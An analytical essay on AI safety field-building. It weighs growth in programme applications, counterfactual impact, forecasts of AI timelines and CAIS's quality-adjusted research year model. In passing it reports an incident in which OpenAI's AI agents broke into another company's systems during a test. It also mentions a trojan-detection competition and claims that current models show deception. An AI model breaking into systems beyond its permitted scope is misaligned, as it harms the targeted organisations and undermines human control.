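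Ryan Kidd of MATS gives longer-run growth rates in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications from would-be fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and those from would-be mentors by a factor of 2.2, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by a factor of only 1.25. After three years at those rates, a programme would have nearly six times as many fellowship applicants, and the field would have about twice as many researchers. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025.

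The sharpest recent rise in applications is at SPAR, the part-time research programme run by Kairos, which received 2,400 in one round and 6,000 six months later, in 2026. Many more of them seemed low-quality, while the number of good applications grew more slowly. Kairos reports that many people say recent developments prompted their interest, such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, or the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

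A larger wave of public attention followed in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that many of his former colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how the warning spread within a week from AI companies to households and governments. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that similar warnings had gone largely unnoticed for years, and that events earlier in 2026 had made outsiders more willing to listen.

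Attention on this scale is new. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* quotes Nate Soares, who has warned of extinction for years, as saying that the message "never broke containment until now". *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that the importance of AI to American voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. If Soares is right, the publicity of 2023 reached fewer people than the argument against outreach requires. Any effect of the September wave on applications or careers will appear only in later rounds.

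### Meeting the field directly

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal says that before 2023 many more of the people now doing valuable safety work came through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Bergal lists recent books, videos and essays for broad audiences, including the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

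This is only a funder's impression, but other accounts are consistent with it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or help them hire. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields including government, law, healthcare and technology. Several interviewees thought that public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the existing community, and that job losses in government, non-profits and technology companies gave some of those people a reason to move.

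Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is too old to show how much effective altruism conferences or university groups matter to people who have become interested in AI safety since then. A programme meant to lead people from effective altruism to AI safety may be much less necessary now. But people who came through effective altruism had often already spent years among friends who took changing careers seriously. Someone who worries about AI after reading the news may have nobody to discuss it with.

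### When more unaided entry makes a programme more useful

A programme can become either more or less valuable when more people would enter the field without it. Suppose that a programme triples each participant's odds of entering the field. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1.

| Would enter unaided | Enter after the programme | Gain in percentage points | Share of entrants who would have come anyway |
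|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 40% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 67% |
| 80% | 92% | 12 | 87% |

The gain from a programme at first rises with the share of people who would enter without it, because a programme can do little for people who are very unlikely to enter. The gain peaks at about 27 percentage points, when 37% would enter anyway, then falls because fewer people are left to persuade.

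The last column shows why alumni surveys could mislead. As unaided entry rises from 1% to 50%, each participant adds about 13 times as much to the field, but the share of a programme's entrants who would have come anyway doubles. An organiser who saw only that share would think the programme was becoming less useful.

Public attention could therefore raise the impact of one programme and lower that of another. Students who drop in on a university group's introductory talk probably had well under a 10% chance of a safety career, so attention may increase what the group adds. Applicants to a selective fellowship may already have had roughly even odds, and attention could raise those odds to a point where the fellowship adds less. Kairos's applicants probably include both kinds, so it is hard to say whether attention has raised or lowered SPAR's impact.

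This assumes the programme still triples the odds after public attention has changed who takes part. That is doubtful if the programme mainly tells people things they could now learn from the news.

### Introducing, converting, screening and placing

Outreach can introduce people to AI safety, get interested people to change careers, identify able applicants, and place them in jobs. Public attention to AI risk affects each of these differently.

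In an invented group of 10,000 students, 2% of those who know that AI safety careers exist go on to have one. Public attention raises the number who know from 1,000 to 8,000. One possible programme tells everyone about the field. Another holds workshops for those who already know about it and raises their chance of entering from 2% to 4%.

| | 1,000 students know | 8,000 students know |
|---|---|---|
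| Enter with no programme | 20 | 160 |
| Added by telling everyone | 180 | 40 |
| Added by workshops | 20 | 160 |

Public attention cuts the value of introducing people to the field by more than three-quarters and multiplies the potential value of converting them by eight. Workshops get the full eightfold gain only if they have room for all 8,000 students. A workshop that fills 30 places at random from people who know about the field adds 0.6 of a person with or without the extra attention. To benefit from the attention, it must expand or choose better participants. Kairos is trying to expand, and expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026.

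Public attention only partly replaces outreach as a way of introducing people to AI safety. According to Shor's polling, 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but few of them will know that people with their skills work on the problem. News coverage that mentions safety researchers might have told Max Nadeau this in high school, but it would be less likely to tell an accountant that safety organisations need accountants.

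Turning interest into a career often takes personal contact. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, told Bergal that he was given *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, when he arrived at Harvard. He credits much of what followed to students in the safety group there, who repeatedly pushed him to apply for programmes and made him feel they believed in him. Bergal speculates from anecdotes that programmes and events often lead people who have followed the subject online in a detached way to seriously consider a career change. Kairos thinks short workshops are the best method it knows for getting people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work.

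However, alarming news can also bring people into the field. Kairos has seen many more people take risks to enter it, such as leaving university or well-paid jobs, and attributes this to a stronger sense of urgency. Some experienced people will arrive already convinced. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from a Google team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Someone like him doesn't need to be persuaded of the danger, but may need help finding a job that reduces it.

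Public attention increases the work of screening applicants. If staff spend five minutes on each application, 2,400 applications take 200 hours and 6,000 take 500 hours, or about 12 weeks of one person's work. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that some employers spend as little as 30 seconds on a CV. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the job, apparently with AI, that they could not discuss the experience they had listed when a recruiter called. As CVs become less reliable, a mentor's report on three months of someone's work becomes more useful to an employer.

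The same interviews show that people can be informed, motivated and experienced and still not get into AI safety. Thirteen interviewees called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages of selection over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these professionals had responded to an earlier article about the same problem, so people who had moved easily were probably less likely to take part.

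Five of the people on the hiring side described checking whether candidates knew the community's vocabulary, events and programmes. A fellowship can teach an outsider to pass this check, but the field gains little if the outsider then displaces someone equally good. Employers could get some of the fellowship's benefit more cheaply by dropping the check.

Programmes also give newcomers mentors, which news coverage does not. Kidd argued in an older comment that the realistic alternative to MATS for many junior researchers was to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor would take them on. Many skilled applicants whom MATS had rejected could find nothing better. Mentors may be easier to find now, since mentor applications have been growing faster than fellow applications, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2025–26, compared with all of them in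 summer 2022. But the lower acceptance rate also suggests that many who offer to mentor don't meet MATS's standard. And where there are too few junior posts, more interest mainly increases competition for them.

### Other reasons for rising applications

A rise in applications doesn't show that people would enter the field without programmes, since everyone who applies to SPAR is asking for a programme's help. Some applicants learned about the field from other programmes, so outreach may have caused part of the rise. Kairos itself went from supporting 15 university group organisers a semester to over 100, and the members of their groups are natural applicants to SPAR.

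Pay and the number of places matter too. In May 2026 Anthropic was expanding its AI safety fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week in the United States, or about $200,000 a year. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports that the fellowship also covers the engineering of large AI systems and reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding it, so people who simply want a career in AI have good reason to apply. AI tools also make applications quicker to write, and one person can apply to several programmes or reapply to the same one, as a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had done.

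Programmes could learn more by tracking the applicants they reject. If public attention has made people more likely to enter the field without a programme's help, applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected in 2026 should enter more often than those it narrowly rejected in 2023. Researchers would have to separate out applicants who joined another fellowship. They would also have to account for the number of jobs available, since a shortage could lower the entry rate even if applicants were more motivated.

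Safety organisations could also ask everyone they hire how they first heard of the field, why they applied, and which programmes they had attended. A growing share who had attended none would be much better evidence that people are entering the field on their own. The answers might differ by type of work, since an engineer who read about the Hugging Face attack may know enough to apply for a security job, while someone hoping to do alignment research may still need a mentor.

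## What it is worth to bring someone into the field sooner

As more people enter AI safety unaided, more of what programmes achieve comes from getting people into the field sooner. An earlier start adds little over a 40-year career, but it matters much more if the work will count for only a few more years. Critics are therefore wrong to treat "they would have come anyway" as settling the question, as they often do. A researcher's work may stop counting because AI systems become better at it than people, a catastrophe happens first, or governments and companies have already made the decisions it could have influenced.

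Suppose a fellowship makes a recruit useful after nine months, and she would otherwise have become useful after two years and nine months.

| Years for which work still counts | Useful years with the fellowship | Useful years without it | Share the fellowship supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 89% |
| 10 | 9.25 | 7.25 | 22% |
| 20 | 19.25 | 17.25 | 10% |

The fellowship adds two years of work. Those two years are two-thirds of her total contribution if her work counts for 3 years, and a tenth if it counts for 20.

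A recruit who would never have entered without the fellowship adds 2.25 years if work counts for 3 years and 19.25 if it counts for 20. Such a new entrant is worth only an eighth more than an early arrival in the first case, but nearly ten times as much in the second. An evaluator who expects 20 years should therefore care much more about which kind of recruit a fellowship attracts than one who expects 3.

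The invented fellowship with 100 alumni had 15 new entrants and 20 people who came a year early. If work counts for three years from the day they start, the new entrants add 45 years of work and the early arrivals add 20, so the early arrivals account for 31% of the total. If it counts for 20 years, the new entrants add 300 years and the early arrivals still add 20, which is 6% of the total.

These sums assume that the early arrival displaces nobody.

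### Two forecasts that disagree

Forecasters disagree by decades about how long human research will matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their update was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping.

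*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median expert forecast of 2050. The experts were forecasting when most of their panel would agree that AI can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. This milestone would roughly mark the point at which AI could do a safety researcher's job.

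A single date hides how uncertain each forecast is. A simple way to get a spread of dates is to assume that work has the same chance of ceasing to count in every year, and to set that chance so that it has an even chance of ending by the forecast's date. If that date is m years away, and a programme brings someone in s years sooner, the programme supplies this share of the person's useful work:

1 − (1/2)^(s/m)

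The term (1/2)^(s/m) is the chance that work still counts after a delay of s years, so it is also the share of the person's value that would have survived the delay. The formula ignores retirement, so the table counts only the next 40 years for the slow forecast. The table starts at the beginning of 2027, and its middle row is invented.

| Even chance that work stops counting within | Expected useful years with the fellowship | Expected useful years without it | Share the fellowship supplied |
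|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (middle of the range given by Lifland and colleagues) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 23 years (the median expert) | 22.5 | 20.6 | 8% |

The share would be 58% at one end of the range given by Lifland and colleagues and 88% at the other. But a larger share doesn't mean a larger benefit, since the fellowship adds only about 0.6 of a useful year on the fast forecast, compared with 1.9 on the slow one. The gain is smaller because work may well stop being useful before the recruit is ready. A funder who believes the fast forecast should worry less about whether fellows would have come anyway and more about whether they will be useful in time. The smaller gain could still be worth more if a year of safety work matters more shortly before such AI arrives.

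The record of past forecasts somewhat supports the fast side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that fast forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than those forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening.

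In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warns against any plan that fails either if the crucial events come in 2027 or if they come later.

Forecasts of fast AI progress can also change quickly. Lifland's median date for AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. An evaluator who allowed three years before the report and one year after it would raise the fellowship's share from 37% to 75%, although the fellowship had not changed. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though they call for a pause. A long pause would give newcomers more time, so entering the field sooner would account for a smaller part of their contribution.

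Slow forecasts vary even more, but the variation matters less because, beyond a couple of decades, retirement limits a career more than AI does. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, covers a survey in which the group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when certain milestones would have an even chance of being reached. The answer was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that could automate every occupation. The answers date from December 2024, and only 10% of the people invited replied. By the table's method, the fellowship supplied about 11% of the recruit's useful work if the date is 2042, and about 6% if it is 2098.

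### When early work is worth more

So far every year of work has counted equally. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that an hour of work can be worth ten times more or less depending on when someone does it.

Ord's main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought that specific research done now might easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

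Other considerations favour starting early:

- Course setting, or working out what a movement should aim for, is worth more early because people waste less effort going the wrong way.
- Self-improvement, such as a degree or better management, pays off for longer if it comes sooner.
- Growth creates more labour later. Ord thought that an early hour spent drawing others into a cause could produce a hundred later hours.
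- Some research has steps that people can only do in sequence, so adding more researchers near the end doesn't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure of this one.

He concluded that people should put more effort into setting direction, building skills and recruiting over the next decade, and more into research on specific dangers in the decades after that. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, gives the subject academic credibility, or helps a movement raise money. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

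Ord assumed about 25 to 35 years, based on a survey in which experts gave 2040 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI. If the 2050 forecast is right, the field still has nearly as long as he assumed, and most of his advice still holds. But the field should do specific research now if Lifland and colleagues are right, because recruiting may not produce results in the time left.

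Suppose a researcher can spend the next year either on her own work or on persuading one equally able person to join the field. He would start at the end of that year and become useful nine months later. Recruiting him makes up for her lost year of research if work counts for at least 2.75 more years. If he needed 2.75 years to become useful, work would have to count for at least 4.75 more years.

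If there is an even chance that work will stop counting within one year, her own research is worth an expected 0.7 useful years, and recruiting someone who would never have entered the field otherwise is worth only 0.4. Research is the better choice unless she can recruit two such people. If there is an even chance that work will stop counting within three years, her research is worth 0.9, recruiting someone who would never have come is worth 2.9, and recruiting someone who would have come two years later anyway is worth 1.1. Recruiting is then better even if it only brings someone in two years sooner.

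Another argument for recruiting early is that funding may grow faster than the supply of people who can spend it well. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected much more funding soon, partly from donors who had made their money at Anthropic, and programmes take time to train people. If the commenter is right, someone who enters two years early may fill a post that would otherwise stay empty.

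### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and tries to expand the field, built a model that can quantify the value of someone entering the field sooner. CAIS's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool).

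CAIS adjusts other work up or down from this standard. It counts an hour from a professor as ten hours from a research scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of an hour from a research scientist. It then multiplies hours by ability, the relevance of the topic, productivity at that stage of a career, the chance that the person is still working in AI, and a discount for work done later. It adds up the product over 60 years, with and without the programme, and takes the difference as the benefit.

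In CAIS's simplest example, a $100,000 programme supports 100 researchers. Without it, all of them would work on irrelevant topics for 60 years, but with it, each has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. The programme therefore adds an average of 0.6 QARYs per researcher, or 60 in total, which is 600 per $1 million.

CAIS applied the model to three efforts aimed at professional researchers. One was a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The others were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The table shows QARYs per $1 million as CAIS added each adjustment.

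| Adjustments so far | Competition | Social event | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 34,000 | 3,100 |
| Adding participants' roles | 690 | 77,000 | 6,500 |
| Adding relevance of their topics | 5,500 | 394,000 | 47,000 |
| Adding productivity, leaving AI, and the discount | 390 | 29,000 | 3,300 |

By comparison, paying a very able scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year produced 170 QARYs per $1 million, and paying a doctoral student for five years produced 35. The event cost $5,200, and CAIS expected that spending much more on it would bring in few extra people, so it doesn't conclude that it should put all its money into social events.

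The event did so well mainly because it cost only about $15 per person and attracted many professors. CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes, and assumed that the event would move their later research very slightly towards topics CAIS considered relevant. It based these assumptions on practitioners' beliefs, then adjusted them for consistency. It acknowledged that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important figure, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after with that of a control group. CAIS also said that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change the results more than a thousandfold, which is far more than the 75-fold gap between the competition and the social event.

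The estimate also depends heavily on what would have happened without the programme. CAIS assumed that half of the scientists, professors and doctoral students in the competition would have worked on relevant trojan research anyway. This put the average relevance of their work at 5.05 without the competition, compared with 5.15 after it. If CAIS had counted everyone who worked on trojans after the competition as a success, it would have credited the competition with about 50 times as much impact, because it would have included work that was going to happen anyway.

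### What the yearly discount does

The last row of the table is about 14 times lower than the one above it. CAIS attributes most of the fall to the discount, which treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today. It argues that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early find more neglected problems and influence those who come later. CAIS thought 30% was also plausible, and that shorter timelines would raise the discount.

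At a discount rate of 20% a year, 60 years of steady research are worth about 4.5 years of research done now. In the simplest example, the discount alone would cut the result from 600 QARYs per $1 million to about 45. A 30% rate would cut it to about 28.

Discounting future research lowers a recruit's total value but raises the share that comes from recruiting them sooner. Suppose a programme moves a researcher permanently from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. At CAIS's 20% annual discount, this is worth about 45 QARYs. If the researcher would have moved two years later anyway, the programme adds about 16 QARYs, or 36% of the full value. That share would be 3% without a discount (2 years out of 60) and 51% with a 30% discount. A 20% discount has the same effect on these shares as a 20% chance each year that work stops counting, which means an even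 chance within about three years.

In CAIS's results, changing the annual discount rate barely affects which of the three efforts looks best, because all of them influence research that starts immediately. The rate matters far more when a funder compares professionals with students. At a 20% rate, a student who needs five more years has to produce three times as much as a professional to be worth the same, and nearly six times as much at 30%.

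Part of the apparent disagreement between CAIS and Ord over whether research is worth more early or late is about what counts as research. CAIS values an early researcher mainly because she is one of three people in a new subfield instead of one of 300, and the others follow her. Ord would call that growth or course setting, which he also thought should come early. They do disagree about research that influences nobody else. CAIS acknowledged the view that the best safety work may need more advanced AI models, but argued that current models already show forms of deception and that current work will largely carry over to later ones. If that argument is wrong, the two years a fellowship adds are the least valuable of a recruit's career, though she may also be more skilled in the later, more valuable years.

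### How quickly newcomers become useful

Every calculation so far depends on time to impact, the time between a person's first serious contact with the field and their first useful full-time work in it. When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated this at one to three years for its most promising participants. It worried that early-career recruits would arrive too late if powerful AI came soon, and considered redirecting much of its effort. By 2026 it had lowered its estimate to about five to nine months and was expanding its work with university groups.

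Kairos's new figure describes roughly the top tenth of participants in SPAR, its research programme, and the top 30% of university group organisers in its Pathfinder programme. Kairos based the figure on how quickly these people had recently been changing careers, but did not publish a measurement. Staff may also be more likely to see someone as promising because that person moves fast. We can infer little from the estimate about the other 90% of SPAR participants.

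The fall doesn't measure how much time Kairos saves anyone, either. Kairos doesn't claim that its programmes caused the fall. It attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency among newcomers, which people outside its programmes have felt too. The recruit in the worked case became useful after nine months with a fellowship and 33 months without one, which fits the new and old estimates. If someone like her would now take 15 months without a fellowship, the fellowship brings her forward by six months, not two years. If work counts for three years, the fellowship then accounts for 0.5 of her 2.25 useful years, or 22% instead of 89%.

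Asked whether short timelines should make people prefer direct work to recruiting, Bergal similarly answered that people, even some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruiting still looks very good. Bergal thought short timelines were a stronger objection to recruiting high school students. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that the field seems somewhat better off each year because of recruiting and training done in that year or the one before.

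The testimonials in Bergal's post show that measured time to impact depends on when we start counting. Max Nadeau went to California for three days, stayed for six weeks, and had three weeks to learn the material for a bootcamp he had agreed to help teach. Marius Hobbhahn's time to impact was about eight years if we count from 2015, when he got *Superintelligence*, but only months if we count from MATS in 2023. A programme that reports only the time from its own start to a participant's first job will look fast largely because it recruits people who are nearly ready.

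Alumni of MATS have reported how much time the programme saved them, but mostly on publications. About a quarter said their publication came out at least a month sooner because of it. Most of the others thought theirs might not have appeared at all, so there is no clear way to say how much sooner it came out. MATS says in a call for applications that it has "accelerated 446 fellows", but that is its total number of fellows, not the number whose careers it showed to have moved faster. It also cautions that what alumni attributed to the programme in a 2025 survey of 123 people is their own subjective view. None of this gives a reliable estimate of how many months a fellowship brings forward a career.

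### Will newcomers catch up with AI?

A commenter on Bergal's post thought that being quick may not be enough. The commenter expected AI to be better than top human experts at virtually every task by 2028, and guessed that half of the people who start seriously on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. On this view, recruiters should already be putting less effort into the people furthest from doing useful work.

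If the guess is right, speeding people up is worth less on average, but it accounts for the same share of what each useful recruit contributes. Suppose half of recruits never become useful, and the other half are like the recruit in the worked case with three years left. The average gain falls from two years to one, but the two years gained are still 89% of each useful recruit's contribution. For someone in between, timing may determine whether she contributes at all. A person whom AI will overtake in 18 months has nine useful months if a fellowship makes her ready in nine months, and none if she needs two years.

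Some evidence supports the commenter's worry. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was as good as expert humans at research taste (the ability to choose which ideas to pursue) on tasks with checkable answers. Much safety research has no such answers, and Naam expects AI to fall short there. MATS's interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall, which fits the worry.

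One person who doubted the commenter's argument replied that most of the good people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the stakes and what could reduce the danger, and very little from their research. The same person added that programmes attract very able people who already use AI to improve their work, so nobody needs five years of experience to contribute. The commenter accepted that their own argument applies much less to policy and communications, but answered that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, since mentors gain nothing from working with them. The commenter also expected that AI agents would soon be able to replace anyone who manages other AI agents without knowing enough about safety.

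A fellowship that accepts the objection could still choose people for whom arriving a few months sooner matters most, such as an experienced security engineer who needs only a short introduction to the field. She may also be among the most likely to come anyway. If three years are left, bringing her in a year sooner adds a year of skilled work. A first-year student who needs two and a half years to become useful adds six months, even if he would never have come without the fellowship.
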